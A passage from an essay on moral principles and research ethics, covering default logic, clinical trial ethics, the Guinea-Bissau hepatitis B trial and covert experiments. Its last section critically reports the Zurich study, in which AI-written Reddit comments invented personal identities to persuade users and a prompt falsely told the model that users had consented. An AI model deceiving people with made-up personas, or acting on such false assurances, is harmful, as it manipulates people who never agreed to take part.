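Holton credits the philosopher Timothy Williamson with noticing a technical weakness in the proposal. The principle "If something is a killing, and that's it, you should do it" ought to be false. To show that it is false, we need a killing that is wrong and has no overriding considerations. But we can always add an irrelevant fact, such as "grass is green", to a true principle against killing and treat the result as an overriding principle. "That's it" is then never true of an argument that uses the bad principle,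 so nothing can refute that principle. Holton responds that a principle padded in this way is not a real moral principle, though he admits that the details still need working out.

A more practical limit is that nobody can be certain that line 3 is true. Holton accepts this, and says his principles are better for justifying a verdict than for discovering one. People also tend to disagree about line 3. Two doctors who differ over whether to hide a diagnosis may both accept that an act is wrong if it deceives a patient "and that's it", but one thinks the patient's earlier request not to be told changes the case.

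Mark Lance and Margaret Little take "lying is wrong" to mean that lying is wrong under privileged or normal conditions. These conditions don't hold in a game of bluff such as poker, or when a murderer is at the door. Poker is a harder case for Holton, because there the rule against lying has lost its point rather than being overridden by a rival principle. "Normal" cannot mean "most common", because a professional poker player may deceive people at the table more often than he speaks honestly elsewhere, and his honest conversations are still the standard by which we understand why lying matters.

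Väyrynen thinks a good hedged principle should also rest on an explanation of why the feature matters. For example, perhaps inequality is bad because, and when, it is unfair or fails to benefit everyone. That would also explain why an inequality that results from no unfairness, or that leaves everyone better off, may not be bad. We could treat lying the same way. If lies are wrong because they abuse trust that the hearer is entitled to place in the speaker, a bluff at poker is acceptable because nobody at the table is entitled to that trust. Someone with this explanation can deal with a new case, such as a surprise party, better than someone with only a list of past exceptions. The difficulty is finding the right explanation, since a person who thinks lies are wrong because they cause harm will draw the line elsewhere.

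### Lying to the murderer in default logic

The philosopher John Horty shows how rules with exceptions can support definite conclusions in *Reasons as Defaults* (2007). He uses default logic, which computer scientists developed for reasoning with incomplete information. In default logic, unlike ordinary logic, adding a premise to a valid argument can remove its conclusion. For example, you may conclude that Tweety flies when you learn that Tweety is a bird, then withdraw the conclusion when you learn that Tweety is a penguin.

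A default is a rule of the form "if X, then normally Y". It is triggered when X is true. When two triggered defaults have conflicting conclusions, the one with higher priority defeats the other. In a simple case, one ought to follow the triggered defaults that are undefeated.

Return to the man whose friend is hiding in his house. Before he knows that the stranger at the door is a murderer, he considers answering "He isn't here". We need two defaults:

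- D1: If a statement would be a lie, then normally do not make it.
- D2: If a statement would save an innocent person's life, then normally make it.

D2 has priority over D1. The reasoning then goes as follows:

1. At first the man knows only that the answer would be a lie. This triggers D1. Nothing conflicts with it, so he should not give the answer.
2. He then learns that the stranger means to murder his friend, and that the lie would send the stranger away. This triggers D2 as well.
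3. The conclusions conflict, because he cannot both give the answer and not give it.
4. D2 has the higher priority, so it defeats D1. D1 has the lower priority, so it does not defeat D2.
5. Only D2 is left undefeated, and the man should lie.

He did not have to abandon or rewrite D1. It is still triggered, so the lie still counts against the answer, although a stronger reason outweighs it.

We can also represent the view that the murderer has no claim to the truth, so that the lie doesn't count against the answer at all. Nair and Horty (2014), in *The Logic of Reasons*, call a reason that drops out in this way "undercut". If Eric says that Tweety is a bird and you learn that Eric can't tell birds from other objects, you have no evidence that Tweety isn't a bird, but you have lost your reason for thinking it is. For the man at the door, we could add a third default:

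- D3: If the person asking intends to use the answer to commit murder, then normally disregard D1.

The verdict is still that he should lie. But if the police were about to seize the murderer, the lie would save nobody and D2 would no longer apply. Without D3, D1 would again be undefeated and the man should not lie, whereas with D3, nothing would count against the lie. Two people who agree about the original case could use this one to find out whether they agree about the reasons.

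Holism is true in this small system, because being a lie counts against an answer in ordinary conversation but may carry no weight when a murderer is at the door. Yet three written rules produce this variation, so the system is a working example of the generalists' reply to Dancy. It does not show that three rules, or even many more, would be enough for all of morality.

The logic doesn't determine which defaults to accept either. Nair and Horty compare this with ordinary logic, which doesn't determine which propositions are true. A fixed ranking of defaults may also fail. Saving a life usually matters more than avoiding a lie, but many people would hesitate if the lie were false testimony that sent an innocent person to prison. Horty lets further defaults determine the ranking, which can account for that hesitation, but someone still has to judge what those defaults should be. Nair and Horty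 also think existing theories don't adequately explain how several weaker reasons accumulate against a stronger one.

### Are any principles exceptionless?

Some moral principles seem to have no exceptions. Hardly anyone can think of a case in which it would be right to torture a baby just for fun. Berker notes that even Dancy has conceded he may have to accept a "privileged few" reasons that always count the same way, "including probably the intentional inflicting of undeserved pain".

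Much of the strength of these examples comes from their wording. The phrase "just for fun" excludes every purpose that might justify the act. If a terrorist threatens to kill a thousand people unless someone tortures a baby, anyone who complies to save the thousand is not doing it just for fun. For those who agree with Ross that motives do not affect whether an act is right, we can reword the principle as "it is wrong to torture a baby when nobody gains anything but amusement", which also excludes everything that might justify it. Both versions are informative and very probably true, but they are so narrow that they settle no case people were unsure about.

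The philosopher Ravi Thakral fits such principles in with the others by comparing moral principles to generic statements, some of which allow many more exceptions than others. "Mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" is true although most mosquitoes don't carry it, "mosquitoes have wings" allows far fewer exceptions, and "in chess, bishops move diagonally" allows none. Thakral suggests that "stealing is wrong" may allow more exceptions than "pleasure is good", and that the prohibition on torturing babies for fun is like the rule about bishops.

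A contributory principle can apply much more widely without exceptions because it doesn't have to settle whether an act is right overall. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, suggests that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an act. A vet who gives a dog a painful injection may be acting rightly, but the pain still counts against the injection, which is why she should use a painkiller if she can. The restriction to non-rational beings avoids some objections, since a dog cannot deserve to suffer for a crime or choose to suffer to finish a marathon. Anyone who rejects Crisp's principle has to describe a case in which an animal's suffering doesn't matter at all, which is much harder than describing one in which something else matters more.

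Other principles seem exceptionless because the verdict is part of the meaning of a word. If "murder" means wrongful killing, then "murder is wrong" is true in every case, but only trivially, so particularists have no reason to deny it. Nobody can use it to find out whether a killing was wrong, because they would already need to know that to call it murder. When opponents of euthanasia say "euthanasia is murder, and murder is wrong", the dispute is about whether euthanasia is murder.

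Words such as "cruel" and "dishonest" fall somewhere in between, because they describe an act and usually also condemn it. Crisp has argued elsewhere that dishonesty always counts against an act, but that lying does so only when it is dishonest. That may be right, but we would still have to judge whether a particular lie is dishonest. Rebecca Stangl thinks that vices always count against an act, although virtues don't always count in favour. Mercy, for instance, may help to make an act wrong if it leads someone to commit a serious injustice. Dancy thinks that the force of nearly all such words can vary from case to case.

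To check whether a principle relies on a word that already implies a moral judgment, we can replace the word with a plain description of the act. In English law, a son who smothers his dying mother at her request commits murder, whatever anyone thinks of its morality. "Murder, as English law defines it, is always wrong" is therefore a substantive moral claim, and someone who thinks the son acted rightly has to reject it.

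## Which details of a medical trial decide whether it is ethical?

Medical research relies heavily on principles that leave room for judgement. In a clinical trial, doctors give some people a treatment and others something else, usually at random, and compare what happens. Participants accept risks partly for the sake of future patients, which people receiving ordinary medical care don't have to do. The Belmont principles cover such research in broad terms. *What Makes Clinical Research Ethical?* (2000), by the bioethicists Ezekiel Emanuel, David Wendler and Christine Grady, is more detailed and sets out seven requirements. Whether a trial meets them depends on specific details of its protocol.

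| Requirement | What it asks of researchers | Where to look in the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Social or scientific value | Ask a question whose answer will help someone | Who benefits; plans to publish |
| Scientific validity | Use a design that can answer the question | Comparator, number of participants, outcomes |
| Fair selection of subjects | Choose people for scientific reasons, not because they are poor or easy to reach | Eligibility |
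| Favourable balance of risks and benefits | Keep risks low, and justify those that remain | Dose, comparator, stopping rule |
| Independent review | Let people with no stake in the trial check the plan | Record of approvals |
| Informed consent | Make sure people understand the trial and join freely | Consent form and procedure |
| Respect for subjects | Let people leave, protect their privacy, watch over their health and tell them the results | Withdrawal rules, follow-up |

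Emanuel and his colleagues held that a trial is ethical if and only if it meets all seven requirements, though how to meet them varies with local conditions. They stressed that consent alone is not enough. A woman may freely join a trial that has too few patients to produce useful results, and so take the risk for nothing. But the requirements use the words "fair" and "favourable", which already contain a moral judgement, so two people can accept the whole list and still disagree about a trial.

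Many of these disagreements arise from the comparator, which is what patients receive if they don't get the tested treatment. A doctor owes each patient the best care she can give, but in a randomised trial chance decides what the patient gets. If she believes one treatment is better, she seems to wrong half her patients by enrolling them. In *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (1987), the philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued that she can still enrol them if specialists honestly disagree about which treatment is better, a state he called clinical equipoise. Some earlier writers had required the doctor herself to be undecided, but hardly anyone stays exactly undecided after seeing the first few results. Under Freedman's rule, a surgeon who leans towards operating can enrol her patients in a trial that compares surgery with tablets, because equally competent colleagues would prescribe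 the tablets. Freedman added that the trial must have a good chance of settling the disagreement.

Freedman's condition seems too strict for some trials. No expert thinks a sugar pill treats hay fever as well as existing drugs, but a volunteer who takes one for a week to help test a new drug risks only a week of symptoms. Franklin Miller and Howard Brody argued in 2003 that requiring equipoise confuses research with medical care, and that researchers should instead avoid exploiting people or exposing them to excessive risk. They seem right about hay fever. The two views differ much less when going untreated could cause serious and lasting harm.

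### Deliberately infecting people

Some studies that deliberately infected people were atrocities. From 1946 to 1948, a US Public Health Service team led by John Cutler exposed people in Guatemala to syphilis, gonorrhoea and chancroid, mainly to test ways of preventing infection after exposure. An American presidential commission that investigated in 2011 counted 1,308 people exposed, including prisoners, soldiers, psychiatric patients and sex workers. The team did not ask the subjects for consent, deceived many of them, and left records of treatment for only 678. Cutler infected a psychiatric patient named Berta again when she was close to death.

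Members of the same research programme had earlier infected prisoners with gonorrhoea in Terre Haute, Indiana, where they explained the study and used only volunteers. They therefore knew how to ask for consent but didn't do so in Guatemala.

The hepatitis studies at Willowbrook, a New York state institution for children with intellectual disabilities, are harder to judge because the researchers had a serious defence. From 1956 into the early 1970s, Saul Krugman and his colleagues deliberately gave hepatitis to newly admitted children. Hepatitis was so common in the crowded wards that most newcomers would have caught it anyway. Krugman argued that children in his special unit had a mild infection under good medical care, away from the other diseases on the wards. Their parents had signed consent forms. The studies also produced important evidence that there were two kinds of hepatitis, and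 an early step towards a hepatitis B vaccine.

The parents' consent was weaker than it looked. When overcrowding closed Willowbrook's ordinary wards to new admissions for a time in the 1960s, the hepatitis unit still had room, so a desperate family might have had to choose between the study and no place at all. Krugman's claim that the children would have been infected anyway assumes the wards would stay as they were, but New York State ran Willowbrook and could have reduced the crowding. The children themselves could not consent, and they could expect no benefit from the infection that better wards would not have given them.

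In a human challenge trial, researchers infect volunteers under controlled conditions to study a disease or test a vaccine. In a British trial of this kind, which Ben Killingley and colleagues reported in 2022, researchers put the COVID-19 virus into the noses of 36 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 29. The volunteers had not been vaccinated and were not known to have had the disease. The researchers started with a very small dose, 10 TCID50, so that they could raise it if too few people became infected. (One TCID50 is the amount of virus that infects half of the cell cultures exposed to it.)

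The researchers excluded anyone with known risk factors for severe illness, and a specialist ethics committee reviewed the plan. The volunteers stayed in a London hospital for at least two weeks, where doctors monitored them and the virus could not spread to their families. Some of the first to become infected received the antiviral drug remdesivir as a precaution. Two of the 36 turned out to have antibodies already, and 18 of the other 34 became infected. Sixteen of the 18 had mild to moderate symptoms, and nobody became seriously ill. The study also tracked the infection unusually precisely, showing that virus levels rose within about two days and peaked at around five.

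The study still had drawbacks. Most of the infected volunteers lost some or all of their sense of smell for a time, and a few hadn't fully recovered it after three months. William Trender and colleagues reported in 2024 that the infected volunteers did slightly worse on tests of memory and reasoning than the uninfected ones for up to a year, although none had reported such problems themselves. Nobody could have told the volunteers the exact long-term risks in advance. The benefits were also smaller than supporters had hoped in 2020, because several vaccines were already in use when the first volunteers received the virus in March 2021. A reasonable person could think the study wasn't worth doing and still see that it was morally different in kind from the Guatemala experiments.

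We can find which details separate the three studies by changing them one at a time. If the London team had told volunteers that the virus was a vaccine, the study would have been seriously wrong, even with the same dose and results. If the volunteers had been fully informed 80-year-olds, their consent would not have justified the high risk of death. If doctors had given the London dose to the children at Willowbrook, a low risk would not have made it fair to choose them when adults could volunteer.

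Challenge trials can also save many lives. An Oxford trial in which volunteers drank typhoid bacteria, published in 2017, provided evidence for a vaccine that the World Health Organization (WHO) now recommends. Typhoid suits this method because antibiotics normally cure it. The same is true of Shigella, a bacterium that causes dysentery. In late 2024, the companies Valneva and LimmaTech started a trial in which volunteers receive a vaccine or a placebo and are then infected with Shigella. A proven cure isn't always required, and the London volunteers had none, but the risk must be much lower when doctors can't reverse the harm.

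### Withholding a proven treatment

Withholding a proven treatment can be ethical in a hay fever trial, but trials are harder to judge when people could die. In 1994, a trial in the United States and France found that the drug AZT (zidovudine) reduced the share of mothers with HIV who passed the virus to their babies from 25.5% to 8.3%. The women took the drug during pregnancy and by drip in labour, and the babies took it for six weeks. The drug cost around $800 per mother, far more than poor countries could pay. Researchers therefore designed trials of shorter, cheaper courses in Africa, Asia and the Caribbean, and in most of them a comparison group received a placebo.

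Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe, of the American campaign group Public Citizen, attacked these trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1997. They counted 16 trials in developing countries, 15 of which would leave some or all of the women without antiretroviral drugs. Researchers couldn't have given pregnant women with HIV a placebo in the United States, and Lurie and Wolfe thought the standard should not depend on where a woman lives. They proposed comparing the short course with the full course, so that every mother would get an active drug.

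Harold Varmus and David Satcher, who ran the National Institutes of Health and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), replied in the same journal that women in these countries normally got no AZT, so women in the placebo group lost nothing they would otherwise have had. They said the full course wasn't realistic, since many women first saw a doctor late in pregnancy, clinics often couldn't give drips, and mothers needed to breastfeed. The health ministries needed to know whether a short course was better than nothing.

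Whether the placebo groups were ethical depended partly on a statistical dispute. If 12% of babies caught HIV with the short course and 8% with the full one, the short course would be worse, but it might still be far better than nothing. Without an untreated group, nobody could say how much better. Lurie and Wolfe answered that researchers already had good figures for untreated women. Varmus and Satcher thought these varied too much from place to place to be reliable. If Lurie and Wolfe were right, some babies in the placebo groups were infected for little added knowledge. Otherwise, a trial without placebos might have left governments unsure whether to buy the drug.

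In February 1998, a trial in Thailand found that a short course roughly halved transmission, from 18.9% to 9.4%. The American agencies then ended the use of placebos in the trials they funded. The result didn't settle the ethical argument, because a different design might also have given a good enough answer. But both sides could agree that the case for a placebo depended on the full treatment being out of reach in those countries, and on the trials looking for a treatment that people there could get.

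### The hepatitis B trial in Guinea-Bissau

Neither fact held in a more recent dispute over a hepatitis B vaccine trial in Guinea-Bissau, in West Africa. Hepatitis B is a virus that attacks the liver, and mothers can pass it to their babies at birth. Babies infected this way usually carry it for life. It has no cure, and 15% to 25% of people with chronic infection die early of liver cancer or liver failure, according to *Guinea-Bissau officials stop CDC-funded hepatitis B vaccine trial*, a report from CIDRAP, the infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. WHO recommends a dose of vaccine for every newborn, ideally within 24 hours. Guinea-Bissau gave the first dose at six weeks and planned to add the birth dose around 2028.

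Researchers at the Bandim Health Project, a group from the University of Southern Denmark that has worked in Guinea-Bissau since 1978, saw the delay as a chance to run a trial. Its leading figures, Christine Stabell Benn and Peter Aaby, study whether vaccines have "non-specific effects", or effects on health beyond the disease they target. They accepted that the birth dose prevents hepatitis B and wanted to know whether it also makes other infections more or less likely. The CDC awarded the project $1.6 million in December 2025, when Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, was the US health secretary. The researchers said they had designed the study themselves and no funder had influenced it.

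Early reports described a trial of 14,000 babies. The plan appears in full in Bandim Health Project's *The broader health effects of Hepatitis B vaccination at birth* (2026), the protocol of 16 January:

- **Comparator:** All the babies would receive the usual birth vaccines against tuberculosis and polio. A random half would also receive the hepatitis B vaccine, and the other half would receive no extra injection. Both groups would get the ordinary hepatitis B doses at 6, 10 and 14 weeks.
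- **Eligibility:** Healthy newborns up to a week old could join. If a mother already knew that she carried hepatitis B, the team would exclude her baby and vaccinate him at once, but they would not test the other mothers.
- **Consent:** Staff would explain the trial aloud in Portuguese Creole and give the mother a written explanation in Portuguese. She would then draw a sealed envelope to find out her baby's group.
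- **Outcomes and follow-up:** The main outcome was death or a hospital admission for infection in the first 42 days. The team would also follow deaths, illness and eczema to the age of two, and test the development of 500 children at five.
- **Stopping rule:** The team aimed for at least 14,500 babies, but would continue up to 25,000 unless the government introduced the birth dose first. An independent board would monitor the trial, but the protocol set no numerical level of harm at which it had to stop.

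A rough calculation shows how many infections the birth dose could have prevented. An earlier survey found that about 15% of women in the capital, Bissau, carried the virus, so about 7,250 × 0.15 ≈ 1,090 of the 7,250 babies in the group without the birth dose would have had infected mothers. The protocol cites a review which found that the birth dose reduces transmission from mother to child by 72%. If one exposed baby in ten caught the virus without the dose, there would be about 109 infections, and the dose would have prevented about 78 of them. CIDRAP's reports put the risk to an exposed baby at up to 90%, which would raise the number of prevented infections to about 700. The researchers said that press reports exaggerated the risk, and the lower figure may be nearer the truth, since many mothers carry little virus. Even at the lower figure, about 78 children would have caught an incurable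 infection that the researchers had a vaccine to prevent.

The researchers' main defence was that no child would lose anything, because every child would receive at least the vaccines that national policy provided and half would receive one more (Bandim Health Project, *Response to WHO Statement*, 2026). On the same assumptions, the trial would have prevented about 78 infections compared with no trial, and vaccinating everyone would have prevented about 78 more. Both comparisons are accurate, and the dispute is partly about which one matters morally.

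WHO rejected the comparison with existing care, saying that a trial may go without a proven vaccine only if no proven intervention exists or the design is indispensable for answering a critical question. CIDRAP's *WHO criticizes CDC-funded vaccine study in Africa as unethical* quotes WHO's reply to the argument from local policy: "exploiting scarcity is not ethical". The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research, similarly says that researchers must normally test a treatment against the best proven one. It allows exceptions for sound scientific reasons only if participants face no added risk of serious or irreversible harm.

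It may be wrong to help only half the babies even if the researchers could have stayed in Denmark and helped none. In Horton's example of a collapsing building, a bystander may be free to stay outside, but if he goes in, he should not save one child when he could save both with no further sacrifice. Vaccinating the other half of the babies would have cost little money, but it would have destroyed the comparison, and the researchers would not have gained the knowledge they came for. Their strongest argument therefore has to be that they could get this knowledge only by leaving exposed babies unprotected.

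That argument fails for the January protocol, because the team could have tested the mothers. David Boulware, who designs clinical trials at the University of Minnesota, told Inside Medicine's *A newly revised protocol of the CDC-funded Hepatitis B vaccine trial* that tests might cost 1% to 2% of the $1.6 million budget. That is $16,000 to $32,000, or roughly one or two dollars per mother. The team had already agreed to vaccinate the babies of known carriers. In a separate survey of about 250 mothers, they also planned to offer the vaccine to the babies of those who tested positive. So they accepted that a baby known to be at risk should get the dose. Many babies in the trial differed from those babies only in that nobody had tested their mothers.

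In Bandim Health Project's *Ethical Questions About the Planned Hepatitis B Birth Dose Trial in Guinea-Bissau*, the researchers defended not testing mothers by asking what they would owe a mother who tested positive in a country that couldn't guarantee her treatment, and what they would owe her older children. These are real problems, but a doctor who can't treat the mother can still vaccinate the baby, and a mother can decide for herself whether she wants the test. Bandim Health Project's *Hepatitis B Birth-Dose Trial in Guinea-Bissau* (2026) adds that testing might have reduced recruitment and statistical power. That harm to the trial matters little compared with a lifelong infection.

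The researchers also claimed equipoise, arguing that nobody knew the overall effect of the birth dose on health. They noted that some people accused them of depriving babies of a vital vaccine and others of exposing babies to a harmful one, and that the two accusations could not both be correct. But equipoise requires disagreement among experts who know the evidence, and criticism from opposite sides doesn't establish that. The uncertainty also differed between babies. If the mother is infected, the known benefit is large and the suspected harm is speculative. If she is not, the birth dose does much less, so a small unknown harm could matter. Boulware thought researchers could legitimately claim equipoise for a trial restricted to babies of uninfected mothers. He told Inside Medicine that such a trial might still be "dumb" but would not be plainly unethical.

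The comparison with the AZT trials also weakens the researchers' defense. They said the cases differed because no child in their study would receive less than the national standard of care, but Varmus and Satcher had made the same argument for the AZT trials. The important differences are that the AZT researchers were looking for a treatment poor countries could use, whereas Guinea-Bissau could already use the birth dose, and its government had decided to adopt it.

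### How the trial ended

Guinea-Bissau's national ethics committee had approved the study on 5 November 2025. After news of the grant caused an outcry, Inside Medicine published a leaked protocol dated 17 September 2025, then a version dated 14 January 2026. The later version named additional funders, extended the follow-up for deaths and cited the recent weakening of the US recommendation on the birth dose, but it still did not require the team to test mothers. In mid-January an official at the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention said the trial was cancelled, while the US health department said it was going ahead.

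Guinea-Bissau suspended the trial that month. WHO published its objections on 13 February, and the country's foreign minister said soon afterwards, "It's not going to happen, period." But the researchers revised the plan, and Bandim Health Project's *HBV-NSE trial protocol* (2026), dated 4 August, added a placebo, as well as hepatitis B and HIV tests for mothers. Guinea-Bissau's ethics committee had approved a revised protocol on 14 July, and the Danish university's ethics committee gave a favourable opinion on 30 September. The dean of health sciences approved the study on 7 October. According to CIDRAP's *Hepatitis B vaccine study condemned as unethical wins approval from Danish university*, he said it could not begin until Guinea-Bissau's government authorised it.

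The government never did. The health minister, Quinhin Nantote, said on 13 October that the suspension remained in force. Police searched the project's offices on 19 October and seized hepatitis B vaccines. The lead researcher, Frederik Schaltz-Buchholzer, then announced that the trial would not proceed, and the BBC and Al Jazeera reported the cancellation in early November. According to the BBC's report, carried by Graphic Online as *Why a US-funded vaccine trial on babies was cancelled in Guinea-Bissau* (2026), officials were considering introducing the birth dose for all newborns in early 2027.

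The evidence indicates that no baby ever joined the trial. The researchers stated in January that enrolment had not begun, the government suspended the trial that month, and the dean confirmed in October that it still lacked authorisation to start. News Made Clear's *Guinea-Bissau rejects US-funded hepatitis B vaccine trial* (2026) also reports that the university said it had enrolled no participants. Some reports nevertheless gave the impression that the trial had started. Inside Medicine described it in January as "being conducted", and November's headlines said that Guinea-Bissau had "halted" it.

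### Would a different protocol have met the objections?

Testing the mothers and vaccinating every exposed baby would have answered the most serious objection. Medical Brief reported that WHO gave this as an example of the minimum protection it expected. The January protocol already had a suitable rule for known carriers, and the team only needed to apply it to every mother who tested positive. The timing also needed to change, because the vaccine works best within 24 hours of birth and the January plan let even babies in the vaccinated group wait up to a week. The staff would need the mother's test result before the birth or very soon after it to vaccinate an exposed baby in time.

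The placebo addresses a different objection, WHO's warning that the January design invited bias because mothers would know whether their babies had received the vaccine. The main outcome was death or hospital admission with an infection within six weeks. The researchers expected this in 4% of the babies without the birth dose, with 1.4% dying and 2.6% surviving an admission. Admissions therefore made up nearly two thirds of the expected cases, and they depend partly on how worried the mother is. If mothers of unvaccinated babies took them to hospital sooner, the vaccine could look safer than it was. A placebo removes this problem but means giving babies an injection that does them no good. Guinea-Bissau's ethics committee did not allow saline injections in newborns when the researchers wrote the first protocol, and in February the researchers offered to consider vitamin K instead.

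Changing the protocol could not supply better evidence that the birth dose might be harmful. WHO saw no credible sign of danger that justified the trial. The researchers relied mainly on two observational studies of hepatitis B vaccines given later in infancy, which suggested higher mortality among girls. Such findings are often false because vaccinated and unvaccinated children may differ in other ways, such as family income. The researchers could fairly reply that a randomised trial is the best way to find out whether the birth dose is harmful, and that a vaccine for every newborn deserves careful study.

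Their record weakened that reply. According to *Why Guinea-Bissau halted a controversial hepatitis vaccine trial for babies* (Grenada Chronicle, 2026), a republished Al Jazeera report, a Danish newspaper found that the group had left the null results of a trial of another vaccine unpublished for 14 years. The group published them after the newspaper's story. An unpublished trial has little value, so a reviewer would have good reason to demand a firm commitment to publish whatever the result.

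The researchers also needed a good reason to run the trial in Guinea-Bissau. Poverty alone is a bad reason, and the January protocol depended on it. In most European countries, health services identify infected mothers and vaccinate their babies at birth, so researchers there could not have left those babies unprotected. With testing in place, there is a better reason. The researchers wanted to study the vaccine alongside the tuberculosis and polio vaccines in a place where many newborns die of infections, which they could not do in Denmark. The results could also have mattered to other African countries, most of which have not introduced the birth dose.

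People in Guinea-Bissau would have benefited only if their government could act on the results. Suppose the trial had found that the birth dose slightly harms babies whose mothers aren't infected. The best response would be to vaccinate only the babies of infected mothers, but Guinea-Bissau has no national programme to test pregnant women. Unless the researchers or their funders helped set one up, the government would have to choose between giving the dose to everyone despite the harm and leaving exposed babies unprotected.

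## When may researchers experiment on people who do not know it?

The Guinea-Bissau researchers planned to ask each mother for consent before her baby joined their trial. Other researchers experiment on people who do not know they are in a study, and a common view is that all experiments without consent are unethical.

Two well-regarded studies are hard to reconcile with that verdict. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that they had answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with about 5,000 invented CVs. CVs with names common among white Americans received about 50% more calls back than CVs with names common among Black Americans. The employers would have behaved differently if they had known about the study, and each lost only the few minutes it took to read a CV.

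In the PARAMEDIC2 trial, published in 2018, British ambulance crews gave either adrenaline or salt water, at random, to about 8,000 people whose hearts had stopped. The patients were unconscious and couldn't consent, and the crews had no time to look for relatives. After decades of using adrenaline this way, doctors learned from the trial that it kept slightly more patients alive for 30 days (3.2% against 2.4%), but that more of the survivors who received it had severe brain damage.

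Observing people without their knowledge is usually easier to justify than experimenting on them. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) used Wikipedia's public record of edits to study how editors identify AI-written text. The researchers edited nothing and messaged no editors, and Wikipedia's guidance lets researchers analyse its public data without recruiting anyone. Ethicists can still disagree about such work. For *Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses*, Hey, Walsh and Mustafaraj asked two ethicists to review a plan to collect public videos in which young girls promote beauty products. One doubted that the study involved human subjects whose consent it needed, while the other wanted the researchers to justify not getting consent.

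### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, people post an opinion, invite others to change their mind, and award a "delta" to commenters who shift their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments in these debates. The team posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

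The researchers, who have never named themselves publicly, described their method in an unpublished draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* They assigned each post at random to one of three arms:

- **Generic:** A language model saw only the title and text of the post.
- **Personalisation:** The model also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from that person's last 100 posts and comments.
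- **Community-aligned:** The researchers used a model they had trained on comments that had earned deltas in the past.

The models wrote 16 possible replies to each post, and another model picked the best one in a knockout tournament. A researcher read that reply to check that it was not harmful, and the team then posted it from one of its accounts, typically about 15 minutes after the original post.

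Many of the comments included an invented life story. The forum moderators' announcement, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), lists examples including a man who had survived statutory rape, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In a blog post, the software developer Willison (2025) quoted a planned prompt that told the model not to lie about facts but allowed it to "make up a persona". Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used another language model to classify 1,532 of the comments and found that about 43% claimed some personal identity or experience.

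In another prompt, the team told the model that it need not worry about ethics or privacy because the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", though none of them had.

The researchers reported in their draft that 18.0% of personalised comments earned a delta, compared with 16.8% of generic ones, 9.0% of community-aligned ones and 2.7% of comments by human users. The margins of error for the first two rates overlap almost entirely, so personalising comments by guessing people's ethnicity and politics brought no detectable gain. The figures cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts the team answered, because the researchers discarded posts that were later deleted. Of all 1,783 comments, 137 earned a delta, or about 7.7%, still well above the human rate. But Willison pointed out that honest users cannot invent a relevant past when they need one. The bots may have done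 well because they could lie about themselves, and a human liar might have done equally well.

### What the committee advised, and what followed

The ethics committee of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the plan in April 2024, as one of four studies on using AI to reduce political polarisation. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that the committee called the study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding. The researchers broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI, but stated in their draft that the committee had approved the study.

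The moderators also said that the team had told the committee it would use arguments based on people's values, but later switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again. The university distanced itself from the study for a different reason. It told Swissinfo, in *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that none of its researchers or students worked on the experiment while it ran.

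The team told the moderators in March 2025, after it had finished collecting data. The moderators complained to the university, which gave the lead researcher a formal warning but thought that the risks were minimal and the findings too important to suppress. On 26 April the moderators told the forum's members. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". He said that Reddit was sending "formal legal demands" to the university and the researchers, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. (Whether breaking a website's terms is unlawful is a separate question from whether this experiment was wrong.)

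Within days the researchers decided not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* quotes their "full and deeply felt apology" and reports that they permanently stopped using the data. The university promised an investigation and stricter reviews. Neither the university nor Reddit appears to have announced how the investigation or the legal demands ended.

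### The researchers' defence and the moderators' reply

The researchers' best argument was that secrecy was necessary. They said that experiments with consent cannot show how people respond when they don't suspect that anyone is trying to persuade them, which is how people would encounter a real propagandist's bots (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). Bertrand and Mullainathan could have made a similar argument about employers. The team added that the forum's members had asked for arguments against their views, and it considered its 10 to 15 comments a day negligible beside the forum's roughly 7,000.

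The moderators replied that a gap in the research doesn't justify an experiment on people who haven't agreed to it, and that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had studied the same question without such an experiment. OpenAI took existing posts from r/ChangeMyView, had its models write replies, and asked human testers to rate how persuasive these were compared with replies people had written. Nobody on the forum received the AI's replies. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, released with the model in January 2025, describes this test.

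OpenAI's test does not fully replace the Zurich experiment. A tester can find an argument persuasive without holding the view it attacks, and OpenAI did not measure whether the people who wrote the posts would have changed their minds. The moderators therefore went too far in saying that the Zurich research showed "nothing new".

Researchers can make an experiment more realistic and still get consent. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view on universal basic income whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. Participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive content, but not which view the chatbot was trying to change. Their views moved by 0.034 standard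 deviations, about a tenth of the effect of a single openly persuasive conversation.

Velez and his colleagues acknowledge that knowing about the study may have made participants more guarded. The participants also knew they were talking to a chatbot, so the experiment couldn't test how people respond to a machine posing as a human stranger. A researcher could come closer by inviting volunteers to join a new forum and warning them that some members might be AI. This would be somewhat less realistic than a covert experiment, and the Zurich team would have had to show that the extra realism was worth deceiving people who hadn't agreed to take part.

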